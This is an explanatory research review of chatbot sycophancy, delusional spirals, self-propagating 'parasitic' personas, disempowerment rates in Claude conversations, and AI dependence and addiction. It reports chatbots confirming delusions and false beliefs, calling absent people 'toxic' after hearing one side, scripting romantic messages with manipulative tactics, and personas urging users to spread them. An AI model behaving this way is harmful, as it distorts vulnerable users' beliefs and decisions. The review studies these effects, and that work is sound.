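The sample included only people who had come to harm, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. Two of the 19 people account for 48% of the messages. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary users. Chatbots praise and summarise what people write in harmless conversations too, so a high rate of sycophancy in these logs doesn't show that sycophancy caused the harm.

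### Does the chatbot lead or follow?

A chatbot that agrees with a delusion may be strengthening it or just echoing it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same project to look for signs of influence in each direction between user and chatbot. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then built a statistical model that predicted each label from the earlier ones. In the model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with each turn.

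The model predicted the labels much better when it included chatbots' influence on users than when it included only users' influence on chatbots. For each kind of influence, the table shows the initial strength, how many turns it took to fall by half, and how much, on average, the combined effect of all earlier messages raised the odds of a delusional message.

| Influence | Initial strength | Turns to fall by half | Average effect on the odds |
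|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon disappeared. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest effect overall was the chatbot's influence on itself. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. In Chen's experiments, models also kept an emotional stance after the prompt that had caused it was gone.

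This suggests that making chatbots less sycophantic may not be enough. Mehta and colleagues point out that most safety tests check whether a chatbot avoids a harmful reply, and say they should also check whether it can recover after giving one.

But the analysis can't prove that the chatbots changed what anyone believed. If a user is becoming manic, their messages may grow more extreme while the chatbot only matches them. The chatbot's messages would then help predict the user's next ones without affecting them. The labels could also exaggerate the connection. The AI that assigned them also read the three previous messages for context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the user's next message look delusional too. For about a third of the user messages it labelled delusional, most of the human reviewers disagreed.

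An experiment would give a clearer answer if it randomly assigned people to agreeable or sceptical chatbots and tracked whether they developed delusions, but it would be unethical.

### Overvalued ideas, delusions and "AI psychosis"

Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Psychosis usually involves hallucinations, disorganised thinking and speech, and difficulty functioning, as well as delusions. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because that term describes one symptom without implying the others.

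Even "delusion" may be too strong for many cases. The American Psychiatric Association's manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. Psychiatrists also recognise a milder category, the overvalued idea. A person holds such an idea far more strongly than the evidence justifies, but can still recognise when an objection is good and may occasionally give the idea up.

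The man with the prime numbers could have either an overvalued idea or a delusion. His theory is equally wrong in both cases, and the difference is in how he responds when his friend shows him an error. If he admits the error but comes back a week later with a new version of the theory, he has an overvalued idea. If he concludes that someone paid her to mislead him, he is closer to a delusion.

For this reason, the core problem in a spiral may be that a person becomes less able to update on contrary evidence, more than any particular false belief. A chatbot could cause this by answering every objection, so that someone who would once have conceded a point never has to. This account explains why people can keep their jobs and talk sensibly about everything else while one belief becomes impossible to challenge, and it fits the definition of epistemic capture. But some people have always been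 stubborn, and researchers can't tell from chat logs how they responded to objections before they used a chatbot.

Sceptics think most of these people would have become ill anyway. Delusions have long featured new technology. A psychoanalyst's paper from 1919 described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. On this view, ChatGPT supplies the content of a delusion without causing it. Arguing with people about their delusions often doesn't help, so a chatbot that contradicted them might not have made much difference.

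Mehta and colleagues reply that a chatbot could still make a delusion worse. Many healthy people have mildly delusional ideas. Whether these ideas become a clinical problem depends mainly on how much time people spend thinking about them, how sure they are, and how much distress the ideas cause. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can discuss someone's theory with them late into the night, so it could turn an odd but harmless idea into a serious one, particularly if the person is already vulnerable.

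The two positions are compatible, since a person can be prone to psychosis and still be worse off for talking to a chatbot. There is too little clinical evidence to estimate how often this happens. Moore and colleagues cite a report of one patient and a review of psychiatrists' notes, which identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Neither can show how the patients would have fared without a chatbot. Hospital figures would also leave out people with overvalued ideas, who may damage their marriages or careers without seeing a psychiatrist.

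### Personas that users spread

Some users go further and start working on the chatbot's behalf. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes chatbot characters, or "personas", that persuade users to help create more like them. Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found a pattern that hardly existed before 2025.

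The pattern typically began in April 2025, when a user reported that their AI had "awakened". The user then introduced the persona on Reddit with a long statement about its consciousness, and posts about it gradually replaced posts about their earlier interests. Users then began projects with their personas. Many shared "seeds", which are prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", which store the details of one persona so that a user can restore it. Others founded online communities or campaigned for AI rights. By the summer, some accounts were posting almost nothing but AI-written text, much of it about spirals, recursion and consciousness.

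Nearly all the cases seemed to start with ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o, although users often moved their personas to other models. Lopez tried a few of the seeds and found that about half produced this sort of persona, even with GPT-5. The people most likely to be affected seemed to be heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, people with a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, and people interested in mysticism. Sexual and romantic role-play didn't seem to be a factor, which is surprising given how common romantic messages were in Moore's logs.

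In replies to readers, Lopez reported recording 115 cases on Reddit, with more still to log. Lopez guessed that the total was at least about 2,000 and might be in the tens of thousands. This guess was an impression from browsing, not a statistical estimate.

Lopez considers most of these personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs, but says that psychosis is the exception and that some cases are harmless. The term doesn't imply that the AI is plotting, since a parasite needs no intentions. Lopez also takes seriously the possibility that the personas are friends with reasonable requests, or enemies preparing a takeover, but thinks it most likely that the harmful pattern emerged without anyone planning it, through personas that aren't usually malicious.

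Lopez could see only what people posted, and people whose personas encourage publicity are the most likely to post. Someone who had the same experience but kept it private, or lost interest after a day, wouldn't appear in the sample. The sample therefore can't show that personas generally try to spread, or that most of them do harm.

Some users may also be role-playing. Many started with a seed that they knew was supposed to awaken an AI, and writing in a persona's voice with other enthusiasts can be a form of collaborative fiction. It is hard to tell from a Reddit post whether the writer believes it. But fiction can turn into belief. One person Moore and colleagues studied began by using a chatbot to write stories and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character.

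Mental illness is another possible explanation. If people with an existing condition are more likely to be affected, some of them might have joined a different mystical movement had ChatGPT not existed. But Lopez inferred these risk factors from people's posts and didn't compare those people with similar users who were unaffected.

The similarity between the personas doesn't require them to have goals either. Lopez finds it striking that people with very different interests posted about the same themes, apparently independently. But most of them were using the same model, which is likely to produce similar text when people ask it similar questions about consciousness. Different companies' models also learn from much of the same writing. Even if it has no goals, a persona that asks people to share it will spread further than one that doesn't, just as a chain letter spreads because it includes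 instructions to copy it.

One reader objected that Lopez's post included too little about what the users believe. If they think a sentient being is in trouble, posting its messages is kind, even if misguided. The reader compared the post to an account of Christianity that describes how the Bible spreads without mentioning that Christians believe it. Lopez agreed that many users act out of altruism or curiosity, but thought that the personas had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. Lopez also argued that a relationship can be parasitic even if the person enters it willingly.

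Whether these users are captured depends on how they respond to other people. Someone who campaigns for AI rights isn't captured if they will argue the case with a sceptic, however strange the cause may seem. A user who shows every criticism to the persona and posts whatever it writes in reply probably is captured. Lopez reports that many people broke free when their persona told them a lie that was too blatant, so at least some of them could still recognise evidence against the persona.

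## How often do people hand their judgement and decisions to AI?

People seldom hand over their judgement completely. In the first large study of the question, about one in 1,300 conversations with Claude had severe potential to distort what the user believed, and severe handovers of moral judgement or decisions were rarer. Milder forms are much more common, especially when people talk about their relationships. These figures describe single conversations, so they don't measure how many people come to rely on a chatbot's judgement over months.

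Some people say they delegate decisions to AI. In Milton and colleagues' study of young adults, participants who considered themselves dependent on chatbots said they used them for choices ranging from where to eat to "work, health, and life decisions". Other participants had seen people they knew consult a chatbot about decisions "big or small", and a few thought this had stalled those people's personal development. To find out how common this is, researchers have analysed people's conversations with chatbots.

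### Beliefs, values and actions

For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values.

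One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It could distort their value judgement by pressuring them to put economic needs ahead of the environment when they don't rank them that way. It could also distort their action if they know the facts and care about the forest, but ask the chatbot to write their public comment and submit one that doesn't express their view.

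Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers usually couldn't tell whether a conversation had led the user away from those values. Instead they rated "disempowerment potential", meaning how far a conversation could have this effect. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. That position creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. A severe rating indicates a risk of harm but doesn't establish that anyone was harmed.

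| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | AI lets a mistaken statistic pass | AI validates a questionable belief | AI confirms a delusion, such as a government plot |
| Value judgements | User occasionally asks for the AI's opinion | User regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person | User systematically hands over moral judgement: "I only trust your ethical guidance" |
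| Actions | User asks "should I send this now?" | User repeatedly asks what to do about significant decisions | User hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely. Authority projection means treating the AI as a superior, and attachment means forming a strong emotional bond with it. Reliance and dependency means needing it to get through the day. Vulnerability covers circumstances such as a mental health crisis, bereavement or isolation.

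Sharma and colleagues count deferring to an AI as disempowerment only if it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that aren't really theirs. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let someone else take charge, without necessarily being disempowered. They treat lost skills in the same way. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered, because the skill wasn't essential for seeing the world accurately or acting on their values.

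The framework therefore leaves out much of what this report calls functional dependence, such as a programmer who can't finish a day's work during an outage. Disempowerment also differs from capture. The woman who lets a chatbot settle her moral questions is captured because her sister's objections now reach her only through the chatbot. She would be disempowered only if the chatbot's answers conflicted with her own values.

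### How common it was

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened the 1.5 million conversations and removed those with little relevance, such as ordinary coding, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these on all seven scales and described what happened in the more serious ones. Software grouped similar descriptions into clusters. No researcher read the conversations. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates.

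| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
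| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The rate for beliefs, 1 in 1,300 conversations, is about 0.076%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these each day.

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development. (A chart in Anthropic's summary puts relationships at about 9.5%.) Software made up around 40% of conversations, which keeps the overall rates low. A chatbot that people used mainly to talk about their lives could have much higher overall rates even if it gave the same replies.

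The ratings are approximate. To check them, a person rated 50 conversations on the seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But severe cases are so rare that mistakenly rating 2% of the moderate action cases as severe would be enough to produce the whole reported rate of severe ones. In a separate test, the initial filter also discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, which would make the reported rates too low.

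Conversations with stronger amplifying factors generally had more disempowerment potential. Part of this link may come from the method, since the same model rated both from the same text using overlapping criteria. For example, a user who writes "I only trust your ethical guidance" is both handing over moral judgement and treating the AI as an authority.

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations. These are about 10% of the conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, and 2% of those with at least moderate potential to distort actions. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a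 message may never go back and tell the chatbot. This is plausible, but they had only a handful of confirmed cases to test this part of the method on, and a few false alarms could make up much of these small totals.

They found no cases in which a user's value judgements had clearly been distorted. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), an experiment with 53 people, suggests why such cases might be hard to see. Participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot made their judgements stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and the neutral one changed nothing. The effect was large (Cohen's d of 0.74 to 1.58, where 0.8 counts as large) and had grown to between 1.04 and 2.07 two weeks later. Participants didn't realise that the chatbot was trying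 to persuade them, and found it no more convincing than the neutral one. People who don't notice that their values have shifted won't mention it in a chat. But the study was small and its chatbot was deliberately persuasive, so it doesn't show that ordinary advice has the same effect.

### Scripts, verdicts and "Master"

Users most often handed over actions by asking for a complete script. In one cluster, users consulted Claude before nearly every message to someone they were attracted to. Claude told them exactly what to write, which emojis to use and when to reply, such as after three to four hours, and sometimes suggested manipulative tactics. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one, often for 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

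Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. In a cluster of about 50 conversations, users had sent such messages to partners, former partners or relatives, and many wrote afterwards that the message didn't sound like them. Their comments included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Other clusters fit the idea less well. In about 50 conversations, people had Claude write whole news articles, mostly about military or political subjects, and asked for text that AI detectors wouldn't catch. These articles may mislead readers, but asking for them is weak evidence that the users had lost control of their decisions.

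When people handed over value judgements, they usually wanted a verdict on someone they knew. They asked questions like "am I wrong?", and Claude called partners, relatives or colleagues "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. In some conversations it divided the blame by percentage. Users rarely argued, and some ended relationships based on these verdicts. Some of the partners may have been abusive, but the researchers could not check. A high rating here means that Claude made a judgement and the user accepted it, whether or not it was right.

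When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it mostly did so by agreeing with what they already suspected, often about another person's thoughts. In one cluster, users presented glances, emojis or the timing of texts as signs of hidden love, and Claude confirmed this. These conversations tended to escalate, like the delusional spirals described earlier, whereas requests for scripts and verdicts mostly stayed at the same level.

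In one cluster, users addressed Claude as "Master", "Daddy" or "owner". They asked permission to eat or sleep, wrote things like "you know better than me", and let it direct their relationships and finances. Such conversations are easy to misread, because some were role-play and others contained "my master" in code comments. Among the 539 conversations with moderate or severe authority projection, the most common pattern was treating Claude as an expert or mentor. The second most common was users casting themselves as the master and Claude as the servant, which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Authority projection is therefore probably even rarer than the table suggests.

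The cluster for severe reliance is closer to dependence as this report defines it. Users asked "should I shower or eat first", wrote that they couldn't make decisions alone, and worried about reaching their message limit. In conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter of users appeared to have no working support from other people. Most had some support, and the AI filled the gaps in it.

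In nearly all these patterns, users asked for what Claude gave them. Anthropic concluded in its summary that people were voluntarily giving up their judgement and that Claude was "obliging rather than redirecting".

### The rise during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with at least moderate disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%.

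The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months. A change caused by the models alone should have appeared as soon as people started using them. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

Users may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. The share of rated conversations showing moderate vulnerability rose to about 4%, and people's lives probably didn't become that much harder in a single year. Alternatively, as models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have sent fewer complaints about broken code, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

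### Why users approve

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether it involved beliefs, value judgements or actions. When they appeared to have acted on Claude's advice in ways that weren't true to their values, their approval rate was well below average. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify such cases. Users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it continued to approve, presumably because they still thought it was true.

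The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a conversation with a more cautious chatbot. Someone who asks for a break-up message and receives a good one may be pleased that the chatbot did what they asked. Cheng and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that people like being agreed with.

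*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites both findings to argue that chatbots appear neutral while influencing users without their awareness. Approval alone can't establish this. The experiment on moral judgements supports the claim more directly, because participants changed their minds without noticing the attempt to persuade them.

Training on users' approval can reward sycophancy, so it might also reward disempowering replies. To test this, Sharma and colleagues examined an Anthropic preference model (the model that supplies the reward in such training) built to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets.

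When Anthropic's preference model had more answers to choose from, the share of its choices that were disempowering changed little. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are disempowering. A preference model that always avoided them would choose one from a set of eight only if all eight were disempowering, which happens 0.4% of the time. A model that ignored disempowerment would choose a disempowering answer half of the time, regardless of the size of the set. Anthropic's model behaved much more like the second.

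This suggests that ordinary preference training would neither create nor remove the problem. But the AI that labelled the answers sometimes gave different labels to identical advice because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". The test may therefore partly measure whether an answer sounds respectful of the user's choice.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI has published figures on the related question of how many people use ChatGPT emotionally. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as affection, requests for support and pet names. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the same work as covering nearly 40 million interactions. That number seems to count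 classifications rather than conversations, as Phang, Lampe and colleagues report about 36 million classifications.

The study concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Its "power users" had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day, and the study looked closely at about 6,000 of them who mostly spoke English. For most of the signs, most of these users showed them in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. Among the top tenth of these users, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. An average across all users would hide this group. The MIT and OpenAI trial, the other half of the same project, also found emotional use concentrated among its heaviest users.

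Phang and colleagues also surveyed users and received 4,076 responses. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend showed more emotional signs in their conversations, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI was looking for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, so ordinary fondness shouldn't count. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

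OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some users belong to more than one of these groups. The company warned that small changes in method can greatly alter figures this low, and that later estimates may not be comparable to these.

### Asking for personal guidance

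Anthropic's newer study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), gives a better idea of how many conversations involve a personal decision. It began with 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health accounted for 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and money 11%.

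Another Claude model judged Claude to be sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations. The share was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Users disagreed with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users disagreed (18% against 9%). So a user who argues with a chatbot may look independent but still end up with the answer they wanted.

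In 22% of conversations, people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, such as from friends, family, professionals or websites. People in the other 78% may have done so without mentioning it. Some told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't afford or reach a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or who people would have asked instead.

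### Conversations, messages and users

Anthropic's 0.076% for severe distortion of beliefs is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's 0.15% for emotional attachment is a share of people, so the two figures don't show that attachment is twice as common.

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in one week, and 998 of them have five conversations each. The other two are strongly attached to the chatbot and have 50 conversations each, expressing that attachment in half of them. That makes 50 affected conversations out of 5,090, or about 1%, but only 0.2% of users. If every conversation has 20 messages and two messages in each affected conversation express attachment, the share of messages is 0.1%. These three figures describe the same week but differ by up to a factor of ten. If the 50 affected conversations had come from 50 different people, the share of users would have been 5%, with the other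 two figures unchanged.

OpenAI reports attachment in 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. About a fifth of those users' messages would express attachment if they sent as many messages as the average user, but only about 4% would if they sent five times as many.

The share also depends on the period measured. If the same people make up the 0.15% every week, the share over a year is still about 0.15%, but if they are different people each week, it would approach 8%. The problem would be lasting in the first case and mostly temporary in the second, and a weekly figure isn't enough to determine which case applies.

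### Change over months

*Who's in Charge?* rates each conversation separately, and its severity levels depend heavily on how often a behaviour occurs within that conversation. In the rating guide, a user who asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates counts as mild. A user who asks eight times in one conversation about a dispute over a sister's wedding counts as moderate. If the woman who takes every moral question to a chatbot opened a new chat for each one, every conversation would count as mild, even if she had not made a moral decision alone for a year. The same questions in one long chat could count as severe.

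A short period of heavy use can also produce several severe ratings without any lasting change. For example, someone going through a divorce might ask a chatbot about everything for one terrible week, then go back to relying on friends.

Companies' safeguards have a similar limitation. Anthropic says in its summary that its protections work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. OpenAI likewise describes signs of risk that are spread across messages or hidden in otherwise ordinary conversations, but its work on the problem has so far dealt with self-harm and harm to others.

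Phang and colleagues followed individuals for up to three months. For each power user with at least 14 days of activity, they measured changes in the daily share of conversations with each emotional sign, such as affection or requests for support. Most people's use stayed level or became less emotional, while a small group's became more so. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had caused the increases or something had happened in those people's lives. A user who gradually handed over every decision in a businesslike tone would have shown no change on these measures.

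## Is dependence on AI an addiction, and is it always harmful?

Some people use chatbots in ways that resemble an addiction, but researchers haven't shown that AI addiction is a distinct disorder. Dependence on AI can be harmless or even leave someone better off, depending largely on what else the person has in their life and how the company behind the product behaves.

### The features of an addiction

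An addiction doesn't have to involve a drug. As Vasiliu explains, the American Psychiatric Association's manual recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more research. The World Health Organization's classification includes gambling and gaming disorders. Neither the manual nor the classification includes chatbot use, but compulsive use of a chatbot could in principle qualify as an addiction.

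To identify addiction, clinicians look for several features together. Salience means that the activity dominates a person's thoughts and pushes out other interests. Tolerance means needing more of it to get the same effect, and withdrawal means feeling ill or distressed after stopping. People with an addiction also lose control, which typically means they try to cut down and fail, and they carry on despite the harm. A single feature is weak evidence of addiction. For example, new parents think about their baby all day and hate being apart from it, but they aren't treated for addiction.

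Researchers have found some sign of each feature in AI use, mostly in what people report about themselves.

| Feature | Evidence for AI use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Users describe chatbots dominating their thoughts | A sample that isn't limited to worried users |
| Tolerance | Some questionnaire answers | Records of people needing longer sessions for the same effect |
| Withdrawal | Distress after losing access or features | A way to tell withdrawal from grief or annoyance |
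| Loss of control | Reports of failed attempts to cut down | Observation of people trying to stop |
| Continued use despite harm | Personal accounts and a case report | Evidence that the chatbot caused the harm |

The evidence for tolerance is the weakest. *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* (Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali, 2025) links it to users becoming so absorbed that they lose track of time, but this also happens to people reading a good novel. In Kirk's month-long trial, participants found the warmer chatbots less engaging as the weeks passed, which could be a first step towards tolerance. However, the researchers limited conversations to five or ten minutes, so participants could not respond by talking for longer.

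Withdrawal symptoms are hard to interpret as a sign of addiction. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. This may only mean that they were fond of their companions, since people also suffer more when they part from a close friend than from a distant one.

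In the Zimbabwean student survey that Vasiliu cites, 65.8% of the 248 participants reported failed attempts to reduce their use, about twice the share that the survey classed as having addictive patterns. Participants also averaged 18.3 AI interactions a day, which Vasiliu presents as compulsive checking, but a student could reach that number in one evening of homework. Stronger evidence of loss of control comes from a study of teenagers who wanted to stop using AI characters and couldn't, which Yamashita (2026) describes in a report for the Japanese outlet ITmedia NEWS. Use reached 89 hours a week, or nearly 13 hours a day.

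Vasiliu also describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression but no earlier addictive tendencies. He had ChatGPT play five virtual lovers, all based on an idol he admired, and talked to them for about two hours a day. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and dropped the romantic themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. He was still using the chatbot, which suggests that the romance was more of a problem than AI use in general. But this was one patient, and ten days is too short to show that the improvement lasted.

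### The case against the label

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues against the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". They point out that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, especially when people adopt them suddenly. They also note that researchers modelled at least four ChatGPT addiction scales on the criteria for substance use disorders. Like other borrowed scales, these could give high scores to people who use AI heavily for work but don't have a problem.

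Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues want convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (trouble coping with ordinary life) before a behaviour is called addictive. They conclude that research on chatbots hasn't provided that evidence. They also warn that mistakenly calling chatbot use an addiction could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools. Social media research has a similar problem. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) questions scales that borrow substance-use criteria and use one total score to separate pathological users from recreational ones.

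A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* reached a similar conclusion. A team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 studies of people's relationships with robots and chatbots. They found that people can form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*).

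In psychology, attachment has four functions: people want to stay close to the other person, turn to them for comfort, feel distress when separated from them, and use them as a secure base for exploring the world. A parent nearby is a secure base when a toddler explores a playground more boldly because of them. Someone who confides in a chatbot after an argument and misses it during an outage may show the first three. To establish the fourth, researchers would need evidence that having the chatbot makes the person more willing to try things elsewhere.

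One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika. About 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The support may have mattered a lot to them, but people can feel supported by a helpline without becoming attached to it.

The review's final set of studies isn't exhaustive. The detailed records of the original search were lost, so the team had to verify every study again, dropping two sources and adding one they had overlooked. Only some of the studies concern language models, the kind of chatbot people use now, because the review also covers physical robots and scripted chatbots. And the failure of 12 studies to demonstrate an addiction doesn't rule one out.

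Other researchers find attachment theory more useful. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes work that uses the theory to explain how chatbots create deep emotional bonds. The theory could help explain how these bonds begin, even if few of them ever have all four functions of attachment.

A person can depend on AI without being addicted to it or attached to it in this strict sense. Someone who can't sleep when an app is down depends on it, because they function worse without it.

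### The case for the label

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) defend the term "addiction" in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They analysed 334 Reddit posts by users who described themselves as addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be, and compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction. Some users couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious or upset when they tried to quit, or noticed harm to their work or studies. The University of British Columbia, where some of the researchers work, summarises the study in *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*

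The posts fell into three groups. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that escapist role-play was the most common, and that some users preferred their fictional worlds to their actual lives. A second group treated chatbots as close friends or partners. The third asked questions in endless loops, which the researchers call "epistemic rabbit holes". This third type doesn't need a companion. It also differs from epistemic capture, because someone can compulsively ask questions without trusting the answers.

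These posts partly address the criticism from Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues, because they describe distress and disruption as well as heavy use. But Shen and colleagues chose posts in which people already suspected an addiction, so they were likely to find its symptoms. Some users may also have described an ordinary bad habit in terms they learned from reading about addiction. The study can't show how many heavy users have these problems or whether a clinician would agree with their descriptions.

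Other defenders point to features of chatbots that could make them addictive. Yankouskaya and colleagues note that ChatGPT responds seriously to every question, refers back to earlier conversations and helps people feel competent. Using it also requires much less of them than a friendship would. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* suggests that easy conversation and a lasting impression of being understood may be especially compelling to vulnerable people. These are plausible reasons to keep returning to a chatbot, but people have similar reasons to return to any pleasant and useful product.

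Part of the dispute is about what "dependence" and "addiction" mean. Yankouskaya and colleagues use "addiction" for a tendency towards dependence, not a formal diagnosis, and say that relying on ChatGPT for company doesn't inherently lead to it. Dagnino and colleagues found that four of the 37 studies in their review treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, while another reserved "addiction" for more severe cases. Vasiliu ranks problematic use, dependence and addiction in order of increasing severity, but this order is hard to apply because problematic use involves impairment or distress, while dependence, the next level up, need not involve clear impairment. A contented daily user could therefore count as dependent without meeting the description of problematic use.

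The critics have the stronger case for now. Some heavy users may be addicted, but existing studies can't distinguish addiction from depression, loneliness or a habit they regret. To do that, clinicians would have to follow the same people over time and show that loss of control and serious harm persist together, and that no other condition explains both.

### Is dependence harmful in itself?

Someone who wears glasses functions worse without them, and someone with diabetes may die without insulin. Both are dependent, but the dependence doesn't harm them. People also depend on their partners and friends, and most would be worse off if they avoided doing so. If an AI gives a person something they need and can't easily get elsewhere, depending on it may be better than going without.

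Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that treating sustained engagement as a risk can itself harm people. In their view, regulators, companies and clinicians often assume that people with deep relationships with AI have mistakenly attributed humanlike qualities to it and need correcting. Adults normally get the benefit of the doubt about their own experience, but these users lose it as a group, without anyone assessing them individually. If a user insists that she knows what a chatbot is, others may treat even that as a symptom.

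Many users do seem to know that an AI companion isn't a real person. One woman who had ChatGPT play her boyfriend said "I don't actually believe he's real", but added that his effects on her life were real. For people who are isolated, neurodivergent or recovering from trauma, Bye and Kuhlmann write, the choice is often "between AI engagement and silence". They add that people who have been betrayed tend to be wary of attachment, not naive about it.

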